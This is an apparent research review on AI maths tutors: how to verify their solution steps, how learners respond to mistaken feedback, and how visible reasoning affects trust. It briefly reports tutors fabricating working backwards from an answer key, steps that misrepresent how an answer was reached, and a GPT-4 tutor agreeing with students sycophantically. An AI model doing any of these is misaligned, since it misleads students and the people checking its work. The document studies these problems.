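Even when given the reference solution, the best model failed to identify the right step more than a third of the time on grade-school problems. One reason is that the reference may use a different method from the student's. In one example, the student introduced an unknown and took six steps, while the reference used no unknown and took three. Rewriting the reference to follow the student's method helped most models.

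Qwen2.5-72B-Math's accuracy on the grade-school set fell from 45% with no reference to 19% when it was given its own corrected versions of students' solutions. When correcting a solution, it often left the first mistake in place and changed later lines to reach the reference answer, much like the tutors that work backwards from an answer key. In one case, it could do the same step correctly when it solved the problem by itself.

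Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in it. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found a stronger link for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which assessed steps much better on problems they could solve. Both models still did poorly on solutions that contained errors, so a newer model's near-perfect score on school problems does not guarantee that it can diagnose a pupil's mistake. However, the rates in the table come mostly from 2024 models and may now be too low.

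### A marking scheme for each problem

A rubric lists what the judge should look for in one problem. For the car, it might give points for finding each time from distance and speed, adding the times, and dividing total distance by total time. Subtracting 5 from the mean would get almost no points.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem, which had to accept any valid method, and trained a small model to mark solutions against it. This checker had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small model given only a list of the six kinds of false positive and 0.38 for a model that scores steps. Some of the advantage may come from Gemini, which also supplied the marks used in training, but the researchers say they can't tell how much.

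Even among solutions with the full score of 10, 17.6% were flawed, compared with 98.2% of those that scored 0. Someone also has to write the rubric, which is practical for a fixed set of exercises but harder for a problem that a student has just photographed. If a model writes it on the spot, that model must be able to solve the problem, and Mang and colleagues dropped the training problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer.

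Developers can also use rubrics during training to discourage bad steps. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the small model for its rubric score instead of its final answer, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. But errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the model wrote out more of its working and so had more chances to make mistakes.

### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean give the strongest guarantee of the methods discussed here. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from stated definitions and earlier results. Lean would reject cancelling the 6s as a general rule, dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, and generalizing from three cases to all of them.

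The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from the question. If a model translates "average speed" as the mean of the two speeds, Lean will accept a valid proof that the answer is 45 km/h. The student is likely to go wrong at this same translation step. Most pupils also can't read formal proofs, so the tutor has to turn the proof back into ordinary language, which can introduce a new mistake.

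### Human review

A teacher can judge things that the other checks don't cover, such as whether a step will make sense to a particular class. Teachers can review every solution in a fixed bank of exercises once, and thousands of students can then use those solutions. With live conversations, a person has to review every exchange, as in the Eedi and Google trial.

Human checkers also have limits. Mang and colleagues' readers discarded four problems because, even with search engines and language models, they couldn't handle the problems or weren't sure they understood the solutions. Guo and colleagues put each judgement through three rounds with different experts. A teacher with thirty solutions to approve before a lesson can't do that, and fluent text makes it tempting to skim.

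### A valid solution may still be unfaithful

None of these checks shows that the steps are faithful. A solution to the car problem that the tutor wrote from an answer key can pass them all. If the tutor actually got its answer by taking 5 off the mean, a truthful record of that would pass only the calculator check.

Checking can move the displayed steps further from how the tutor reached its answer. If a judge rejects the first draft and the tutor rewrites it until it passes, the student reads an explanation written to pass the check. For a student learning a method, that explanation is usually more useful than a faithful record of the tutor's original process.

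A sound logical link between two lines also doesn't show that the model used one to produce the other. Lee and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B's access to individual steps and measured how much its predictions for later steps changed. They then used those measurements to predict which steps depended on each other in the text, but did not do significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps.

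## What students learn when some of the steps are wrong

No method of checking catches every wrong step, so some will reach students. Two experiments in the proceedings of a July 2025 conference tested how errors affect learning, and their results seem to conflict. In one, learners did far worse on problems where a chatbot had misled them. In the other, learners whose feedback always contained a mistake still improved more than learners who had no feedback.

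### A statistics chatbot with planted mistakes

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested a chatbot for introductory statistics that they had programmed to make specific factual mistakes about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site much like an ordinary online course. They could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as much or as little as they liked. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

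Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a mistake, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. When they encountered mistakes, they averaged 25–30% correct on the practice problems, compared with 60–66% for participants whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues also found that undetected chatbot mistakes lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work.

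Surveys and interviews suggest why so few people noticed the chatbot's mistakes. Some checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already believed. A beginner who assumes that average speed is the mean of the two speeds would see no conflict in a tutor's answer of 45 km/h, and so would have no reason to check it. Others thought the chatbot knew more than they did, especially when they were new to the topic. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its mistakes more often.

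These scores measure performance while the chatbot was available, not learning gain. A student who copied a false claim into her answer would lose the mark whether or not she remembered the claim a week later. The comparison was also quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, although the groups would have had to differ a great deal to produce a gap of at least 30 points. The 15% counts only successful reports, so it leaves out students who had doubts but didn't report them.

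### Mathematics feedback that always contained a mistake

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Everyone worked on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, which contained hallucinations (false statements produced by the model) in none, half or all of the cases, depending on the group. The fourth group received no feedback. For each lesson, learners answered the same two questions before and after practice, and their learning gain was the difference between the two scores.

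Learners who got entirely correct feedback gained significantly more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback always contained a mistake. The group with mistakes in half its feedback did not show a significant gain. Learners who got a mistake every time also spent longer on the tasks and felt more confused than the no-feedback group. The more mistakes the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was.

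Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the all-wrong group noticed the mistakes, spent more time on the feedback and thought about it more deeply. The experiment is not reliable evidence of whether they found the feedback useful, because the published summary contradicts itself. It states that this group rated its feedback as more useful than the other two groups did, but also that perceived usefulness fell as mistakes increased.

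### Why the two results differ

| | Statistics chatbot | Mathematics feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of mistake | Factual errors planted by the researchers | Hallucinations in model-written feedback |
| Where learners met it | In replies to their own questions | In feedback on set problems |
| Main comparison | A chatbot without mistakes | No feedback |
| What the score measured | Practice problems, with the chatbot available | The same questions before and after practice |
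| Sign that learners noticed | About a 15% chance of a correct report | Lower accuracy ratings as mistakes increased |

Much of the conflict comes from the comparison groups, because feedback with mistakes can more easily do better than no feedback than do as well as correct feedback. Suppose a tutor finds the two times for the car problem, adds them to get 3 hours, and then miscalculates 120/3 as 45. A student who had no idea how to start could still learn most of the method from this solution. In Steinbach and colleagues' all-wrong group, every piece of feedback contained a mistake, but some lines may have been correct. Those lines might have helped even learners who didn't notice the mistakes.

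Their summary reports no difference in learning gain between the groups given faulty and correct feedback. This is weak evidence that the mistakes did no harm. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 63 people, and an experiment of that size will often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

The mistakes may also have differed in how easy they were to spot. A learner can catch some algebra errors by putting the answer back into the equation, but she has no similar way to check a false statement of fact. For example, a chatbot might tell her that a *p*-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that there is no real effect. It actually means that, if there were no real effect, there would be a 3% chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Both explanations look equally plausible to someone new to the idea.

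How often the tutor is wrong probably matters too. After three bad solutions in a row, a learner has good reason to distrust the fourth, but a tutor that is nearly always right gives her no practice in doubting it. The group with mistakes in half its feedback had to decide each time whether to believe it, which may be why its gain was not significant. This doesn't show that feedback that is wrong half the time is worse than feedback that is always wrong, because one group's gain can be significant and another's just miss significance even when the groups hardly differ.

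If learners benefited from noticing mistakes, those with more prior knowledge should have gained more from the faulty feedback, because they were better at recognising it as inaccurate. But Steinbach and colleagues found that prior knowledge affected only the accuracy ratings. Perhaps the more knowledgeable learners had less room to improve. The extra time could also have helped by itself, and the researchers controlled neither time nor noticing. An experiment could separate the effects of time and noticing by giving everyone the same amount of time and pointing out the mistakes to only some learners.

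Everyone saw the same test questions twice, so the repetition can't easily explain why one group gained more than another. But a higher score on a familiar question doesn't show that a learner could use the method on a new one.

The experiments suggest that learners can still make progress with faulty feedback, at least when they have reason to doubt it, but that they can lose most of their marks on the problems affected by a believable mistake if they miss it. Jennifer Meyer, who worked on the mathematics experiment, discusses early research on faulty AI feedback in *AI and learning* (2025). Meyer says that learning is still possible as long as students notice the mistakes, and that there is reason to expect their motivation to fall as mistakes increase.

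How much a real tutor's mistakes would lower average accuracy depends on how often it makes them. With the statistics chatbot, a mistake lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points, based on the midpoints of the ranges. In the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found errors in about 7% of GPT-4's feedback. If each of those errors had the same effect, the average loss over all problems would be 0.07 × 35, or about 2.5 points. This is only an illustration, since the two studies measured different things. The loss would also be concentrated in the few problems with errors, rather than spread evenly.

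### A right answer with a wrong explanation

A student who gets a correct answer has even less reason to question the steps above it. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) studied 160 people who made decisions with an AI's advice. When the advice was correct but the explanation was not, people picked up flawed strategies from the explanation and then did worse at the task without the AI.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its task as classifying architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Suppose an AI correctly called a church Gothic but gave its round arches as the reason. Someone who learned that rule would get the next church wrong, because round arches are typical of the earlier Romanesque style and pointed ones of Gothic. The student who learns to take 5 off the mean of two speeds would also get the next question wrong.

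Baer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds, and a similar result from logic puzzles. They caution that such results could come from changes in how much people trusted the AI, not from what they had understood. This concern applies less to the architecture task, because the researchers also tested people after the AI was removed. Still, recognising a style is different from solving an equation, because a learner can check an average speed using the total distance and total time, but she can't work out from first principles that Gothic arches are pointed.

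### When the learner knows that a solution is wrong

Teachers have long used erroneous worked examples, which are solutions containing a mistake that the learner has to find, explain or correct. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites a 2013 algebra study by Booth and colleagues as evidence that working with incorrect solutions can produce deeper understanding than studying correct ones alone. The paper presents this study and Steinbach and colleagues' result as signs that errors are not harmful in themselves.

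The two situations are less alike than that suggests, because the worksheet labels the error. It might read, "Sam says the average speed is 45 km/h. He is wrong. What did he miss?" The student knows not to adopt Sam's method, so she can spend all her effort on why it fails, which is the idea the lesson is meant to teach. If a tutor shows the same working without a label, she must first notice that something is wrong. Li and colleagues' participants seldom did, even with a textbook open and a bonus on offer.

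A teacher also chooses the mistake in an erroneous example. Averaging the speeds is a common misconception, so explaining it should help many students. A tutor's accidental mistake may be a miscopied digit or a muddled formula, and a student who finds it may learn little beyond the need to check.

Raw reasoning traces contain both labelled and unlabelled errors. When a model writes "the mean is 45; no, the times are not equal", the student sees the error labelled and explained, much as it would be in a worksheet. When a model abandons a wrong line of reasoning without comment, the error is unlabelled. The research on erroneous examples therefore offers some support for showing corrected false starts, though it used prepared exercises rather than traces. A tutor could also take a false start from its trace and ask the student what is wrong with it.

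### Shorter replies, expressions of doubt and warnings

If the harm comes from mistakes that students don't notice, a developer could try to make students more watchful. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes with learners in a science and mathematics setting. Making the chatbot less wordy helped learners detect mistakes in logic, but it did not lead them to consult other sources more. Shorter text may make a gap in an argument easier to see, though it doesn't help learners catch a false fact that they would have to look up.

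The other change was to make the chatbot always express uncertainty. Users adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, but the effects on learning outcomes were mixed. The researchers concluded that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that students who stop relying on the chatbot need some other way to stay engaged with the work.

If a tutor expresses doubt about every reply, its doubt doesn't help students find the mistakes. Suppose it gives 100 replies and 7 are wrong. If it doubts them all, a doubtful reply has a 7% chance of being wrong, the same as any other reply. Now suppose it doubts only 20 replies, including 5 of the 7 wrong ones. A doubtful reply is then wrong 25% of the time and a confident one 2.5% of the time, so the student knows where to focus her effort. To express doubt this selectively, the tutor needs some way to recognise its likely mistakes.

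In an earlier classroom experiment, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested reminders about a GPT-4 tutor's limitations in an upper-year university database course in spring 2024. The 199 students who completed the assignment first answered a difficult question alone, choosing any number of five options, and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. In half the conditions, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply by mentioning its limitations and asking students to be careful about its accuracy.

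The tutor often gave poor explanations on this question, partly because it tended to agree when students asked whether an option was correct. After students used it, their scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among the others.

Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as an easy way to reduce overreliance, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The difference in marks fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and the reminders did not detectably reduce the number of options students changed. Students who saw them wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22, which might mean they explained their thinking more. The researchers expect the effect to fade as students get used to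 the reminders. Showing some students the tutor's full instructions beforehand limited the rise in confidence but did not protect their marks.

In their comments, students asked instead for the tutor's accuracy to be guaranteed, or at least for citations to course material that would make checking easier. One wanted an assurance that mistakes in work based on the tutor would count against the tutor and not the student. That is a reasonable request for software an instructor has approved, and it suggests that students may see a standing instruction to double-check as a way of shifting blame onto them.

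Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning on much younger students, seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo, in autumn 2025. The 252 students practised systems of linear equations with step-by-step software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. All of them saw a pop-up asking them to read his messages carefully. For a randomly chosen group, it also said that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. His hints came from fixed rules, and the researchers had put no mistakes in them.

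The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (*p* = 0.02). This is surprising, since they had been told that the source of the hints was unreliable. The two groups did not differ detectably in errors or time taken. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made students more reflective about Maddox's help or less sure of their own work, but they acknowledge that asking for more hints can also be a way of avoiding effort. Because Maddox made no mistakes, the experiment can't show whether the warning would help students catch one. It also can't show whether the warning affected learning, because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

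### Which learners are most exposed

In Li and colleagues' statistics experiment, accuracy fell more among people who knew less about the subject when the chatbot made mistakes. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners with less prior knowledge were worse at recognising inaccurate feedback. These learners also usually benefit most from correct worked solutions. If a tutor shows full steps to beginners and fewer to advanced students, beginners will therefore see more steps even though they are less able to check them.

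Tiffany Li suggests that a chatbot may not suit students who are first learning a concept, and that instructors could introduce it later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. This would reduce the harm from mistakes, but it would also withhold correct explanations when they are most useful. For a fixed set of exercises, a teacher can avoid this tradeoff by checking the chatbot's solutions beforehand.

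Li and colleagues also found that people with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report mistakes. The language difference may arise because a slightly wrong sentence is harder to detect in a second language. Women's accuracy dropped more than men's when they encountered mistakes. The study had 177 participants in total, so these comparisons involve small groups, and the difference between women and men in particular should be replicated before it informs policy.

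Strong students can miss mistakes too. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025) offered feedback from GPT-4o to participants in the first round of the German Physics Olympiad, a national competition for secondary-school students. The model had a detailed scheme of the concepts, formulas and steps that each solution needed. The 38 students who used the system submitted 64 ratings, each for the feedback on one problem. The feedback contained an error in 13 of those cases, but only two students mentioned errors in their written comments.

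On the problem most students tried, those who received correct feedback rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5, and those who received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0. The groups had only 27 and 9 students, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The study did not measure learning.

One student who did object had solved the problem correctly with the axes in an unusual position, but the system called the approach wrong. The student gave the feedback the lowest possible score for accuracy. A mistake like this is easier to notice because it contradicts work the student has already done and trusts. That may be another reason to have students try a problem before they see any steps. A student who has worked out 40 km/h herself will at least wonder about a tutor's answer of 45, though a student who has made the same mistake as the tutor will feel surer of her wrong answer.

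### Valid steps that misdescribe the tutor

The mistakes learners saw in these experiments were errors in the content. None of the experiments showed them valid steps that misrepresented how the tutor had reached its answer. Students should learn average speed just as well from such steps as from faithful ones, so any difference should appear only in what they believe about the tutor.

Baer and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of unfaithful explanations. They showed 200 adults wavy curves. A simulated AI had labelled each curve A or B, depending on whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made that stretch hard to find. A coloured overlay supposedly marked the part of the curve the AI had used. The overlay covered exactly the right stretch for one group and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. Participants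 practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's label after each guess, then predicted its label for 20 more.

| Overlap with the part the AI used | Correct predictions | Named the right feature afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right. The difference between the groups with 100% and 85% accurate overlays could be due to chance, but people with 70% or 55% accurate overlays did clearly worse than those with fully accurate ones. No one in those two lower groups got more than three-quarters of the predictions right. Many people were still guessing even with a perfectly faithful overlay, so faithfulness alone was not enough to make the AI understandable. People's ratings of the explanations matched how well they predicted only when the overlay was fully accurate.

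The test measured whether people understood the AI. It didn't measure whether they learned a subject, and its explanations were coloured patches instead of written steps. The results apply best to a student who needs to predict what a tutor will do, such as one trying to find out why it keeps marking her correct answer wrong.

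## What visible reasoning does to trust and self-assessment

A wrong step does more harm when the student believes it. Seeing a tutor's reasoning might help her notice that the tutor is wrong. It might also just make the tutor seem more reliable, or make her think she understands a problem she couldn't solve alone. Most experiments on this question have tested adults recruited online, and the evidence that visible reasoning raises trust is stronger than the evidence that it improves judgement.

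### Law-school problems with the reasoning shown or hidden

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared three displays that resemble real products. In the study, 559 American adults solved ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with an AI chat beside each problem. One problem asked which of five statements was most like Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem but gave their own answers.

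One group saw only the AI's answer. A second saw a short summary of its reasoning and the answer. A third saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose ten problems, of which the AI got five right, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

| Average per person | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
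| Own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Confidence in own answers, 0 to 100 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw the AI's full reasoning trace scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who saw only its answers, and seeing a summary of the reasoning made no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted that seeing reasoning would raise scores. Both groups that saw reasoning still trusted the AI more, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. After reading the reasoning, they rated their confidence in the AI's answers at about 77 out of 100, although half of those answers were wrong.

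### Overestimation and calibration

People in the full-trace group thought they had solved about eight problems but had solved between five and six. All three groups overestimated their scores, even though the researchers had promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate. The full-trace group overestimated the most because its scores were lower, while its estimates were almost the same as the answer-only group's.

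Another measure of calibration compares confidence in each answer with accuracy. The answer-only group was 80.7% confident on average and right 61.8% of the time, a gap of 18.9 percentage points. The gap was 26.5 points with the full trace and 22.2 with the summary, though the difference between the summary and answer-only groups could be due to chance.

A student also needs to know which of her answers are wrong so she can study those topics again. None of the displays helped much with this. People were only 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this gap did not differ detectably among the three groups.

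The Brier score combines both aspects of confidence. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The groups averaged 0.289 with answers only, 0.342 with the full trace and 0.296 with the summary. All three did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving a confidence of 0.5.

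Participants' comments suggest why the reasoning helped so little. In the full-trace group, 35% said they used the AI as their main source of answers, and only 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

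Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who rated the chat as more interesting and exciting tended to overestimate their scores more. They suggest that people mistake a smooth, enjoyable exchange for evidence of their own ability. But participants rated the chat after finishing the problems, so some may have liked it more because they believed they had done well.

The groups differed in more than the display. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's raw trace, so the full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two used GPT-5. Both models got five problems right, but they may have differed in style and persuasiveness. The full-trace group also had to click to see the answer. The researchers argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the drop in scores more striking. Comparing the summary group with the answer-only group avoids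 both problems and supports a narrower conclusion, that a summary raised trust without raising scores.

Participants were 41 years old on average, and they took no later test without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning affected learning. The AI was also wrong half the time, which makes it a poor model of a current tutor on school homework. With a tutor that is nearly always right, confidence of 77 out of 100 might be too low. But the figures are no evidence that reading the reasoning would help a student recognise the tutor's occasional mistakes.

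### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Suppose a student photographs the car problem but cuts off a line stating that the driver stopped for an hour between the two legs. The whole trip took 4 hours, so the average speed was 30 km/h. The tutor's answer of 40 km/h follows from what it received, and only the student has the information that shows it is wrong.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this kind of situation with 752 adults who played hiring managers. Each participant studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them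 that the AI didn't have this rating.

Participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning a small payment for each correct choice. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another group also saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three. The researchers streamlined the reasoning, which came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, before showing it, so the result applies to something closer to a summary than a raw trace.

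| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from the extra information, percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People sensibly relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did. But when they saw its reasoning, they still agreed with it about 4 points more often and gained less from their extra information. The length of the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that a shorter display would not solve the problem.

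The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret than the effect on agreement because the last row shows accuracy in the second half minus accuracy in the first. Showing reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI was better than an unaided person, and this left less room for accuracy to rise. The 3.2-point gap between no reasoning and extensive reasoning therefore reflects both slightly better decisions when the AI deserved trust and worse ones when it didn't.

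The hiring experiment used an artificial formula and gave participants no feedback between decisions. A student could also notice from the tutor's steps that it had left out the stop, whereas the participants already knew what the AI lacked. That makes the result more worrying, because they agreed with the AI too often even after a direct warning.

### Judging answers to hard science problems

An experiment closer to schoolwork had more mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve problems this hard, so their position was similar to that of a stuck student. Each person judged eight answers, four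 of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one of the following: DeepSeek-R1's raw trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The middle column can be calculated from the published accuracy figures because exactly half the answers were wrong.

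| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this only in part. Compared with the answer alone, the raw trace increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. They also claim that traces increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was lower with the trace (41.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%).

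People accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers only when they saw the two-sided explanation. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so a difference of 6 or 7 points could easily be chance. The experiment is weak evidence for any one display, though it is some evidence against the claim that a raw trace only misleads.

Prior knowledge seemed to matter too. Traces and summaries helped most when people found the problem familiar, while the two-sided explanation helped most when they didn't think they could solve it, as is usually the case for beginners.

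### Which steps the model used

People may trust a trace because they think they can see how one line led to another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can actually see this. They removed one sentence at a time from traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school word problems. If removing a sentence changed the meaning of what the model wrote at a later point, the later sentence depended on the removed one.

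They then showed 80 university graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin if the correct earlier one were missing. The graduates spent most of a minute on each question but averaged only 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A science background, a higher degree or familiarity with AI reasoning made no detectable difference.

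In one of the problems, James does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find how far he runs in a week. The model's later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier line was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that line, the model began a different sentence about what to find first. A reader would naturally choose the line that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model could presumably still get that number from the problem itself.

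Agreement among readers was also a poor guide to the right sentence. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants got 38% right for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that a sensible reading of its traces tended to lead people to the wrong sentence.

The test's standard is unusual, however, because it counts any change in the meaning of the next sentence, even if the model would make the same point two lines later and reach the same answer. Someone who connects "Each sprint is 60 meters" with the line that gives that distance has understood the mathematics but misunderstood how the text affected the model.

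Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by its effect on the final answer. They stopped a solution just before the step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The step's importance is the difference between the two rates. In one geometry solution, two sentences each suggested that the model might have made an error. The first changed nothing, while the second led it to a sign error and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

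Important steps were rare. In solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than one step in 40 changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers asked other language models to find those steps from the text. Even after special training, these judges did much better on solutions with wrong answers than on those with right ones. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55–60% were important when the answer was wrong, compared with 8–16% when it was right. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would have reached only about 60% and 70%, respectively.

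Models trained on many labelled examples also struggled to tell from the words which steps had mattered, particularly in correct solutions, which are the ones a tutor should show. This makes it less likely that the graduates failed only because they lacked practice, although the judges here were programs rather than people, and most of the solutions came from one small model.

### What a learner needs from the steps

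As with worked examples, a student can learn a method from valid steps whether or not they affected the model's answer. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary but have no importance by their measure. Suppose a tutor would reach 40 km/h in 49 of 50 attempts both before and after writing "the first leg takes 2 hours". The line had no measurable effect on the tutor's answer, but a proof without it would be incomplete. Du and colleagues found fewer important steps on easier problem sets, so much of a tutor's working on homework may be logically necessary but have no measurable effect on its answer.

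The student does need to know which steps affected the answer if she uses them to judge the tutor. Three lines that begin "let me check" can look like three separate reasons to trust the answer, though none of them may have affected it, and if she can't follow the checks, she is judging by their tone. A check she can follow herself, such as 30 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 120, is a good reason to believe the answer whether or not the model used it.

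The same is true if she reads a trace to learn how a solver searches for a method. Self-checks and expressions of uncertainty were among the kinds of steps that mattered most often in the small model's correct solutions, but a student reading a single trace probably can't tell which check the solution depended on.

### Students who distrust the tutor and use it anyway

Changing a student's trust in a tutor may not change how much she uses it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. Some explanations were wrong, and the researchers sometimes hid or swapped the authorship labels.

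The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often avoided asking them for fear of being a nuisance or looking incompetent. They expected AI to make mistakes but used it anyway because it was private and always available. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option when she was stuck at 2 a.m. The younger students whom Feng and colleagues interviewed while designing their app gave similar reasons. A ninth-grader said she was afraid her teacher would mock her for asking a stupid question.

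The interviews included only eight volunteers, so they can't show how common this pattern is. They also relied on students' own accounts of their habits rather than observing them. Pal and colleagues suggest that citations and reasoning traces could help students trust AI appropriately. Students said citations would make them more willing to trust it, but the study didn't compare AI with and without visible reasoning.

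There is some evidence that people can trust an AI less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that helps people check an AI's claims about research papers against the evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by 0.44 standard deviations, but there was no detectable drop in how much they relied on it. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest change. Some participants made few edits to the AI's text because they were short of time, as students doing homework can be.

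No classroom experiment appears to have shown a tutor's reasoning to some students, hidden it from others, and measured how much they trusted the tutor. In a university course, Bo and colleagues measured students' confidence, but they varied reminders and instructions, not the reasoning. The home trial of the Zhongkao app gave every student the steps, so it can't separate the effect of seeing them from the effect of having the app.

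### Asking for the student's own reasoning first

Defenders of visible reasoning can reply that these experiments tested poor displays. A tutor could ask "What do you think?" while it is working, have the student write down her approach, and only then show its own steps, instead of presenting them as a finished argument for its answer. If she has written that the average is 45 because it is halfway between 30 and 60, she can compare that reasoning with the tutor's two travel times.

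Fernandes and colleagues propose this, arguing that the student's own reasoning may matter more than the format of the model's. They cite experiments in which people's judgement improved when explanations pointed out how their reasoning differed from an AI's. But they didn't test the proposal. Some of their participants chose to work out an answer before comparing it with the AI's, and they don't report whether those people were better calibrated. Even if they were, they might have been more careful to begin with.

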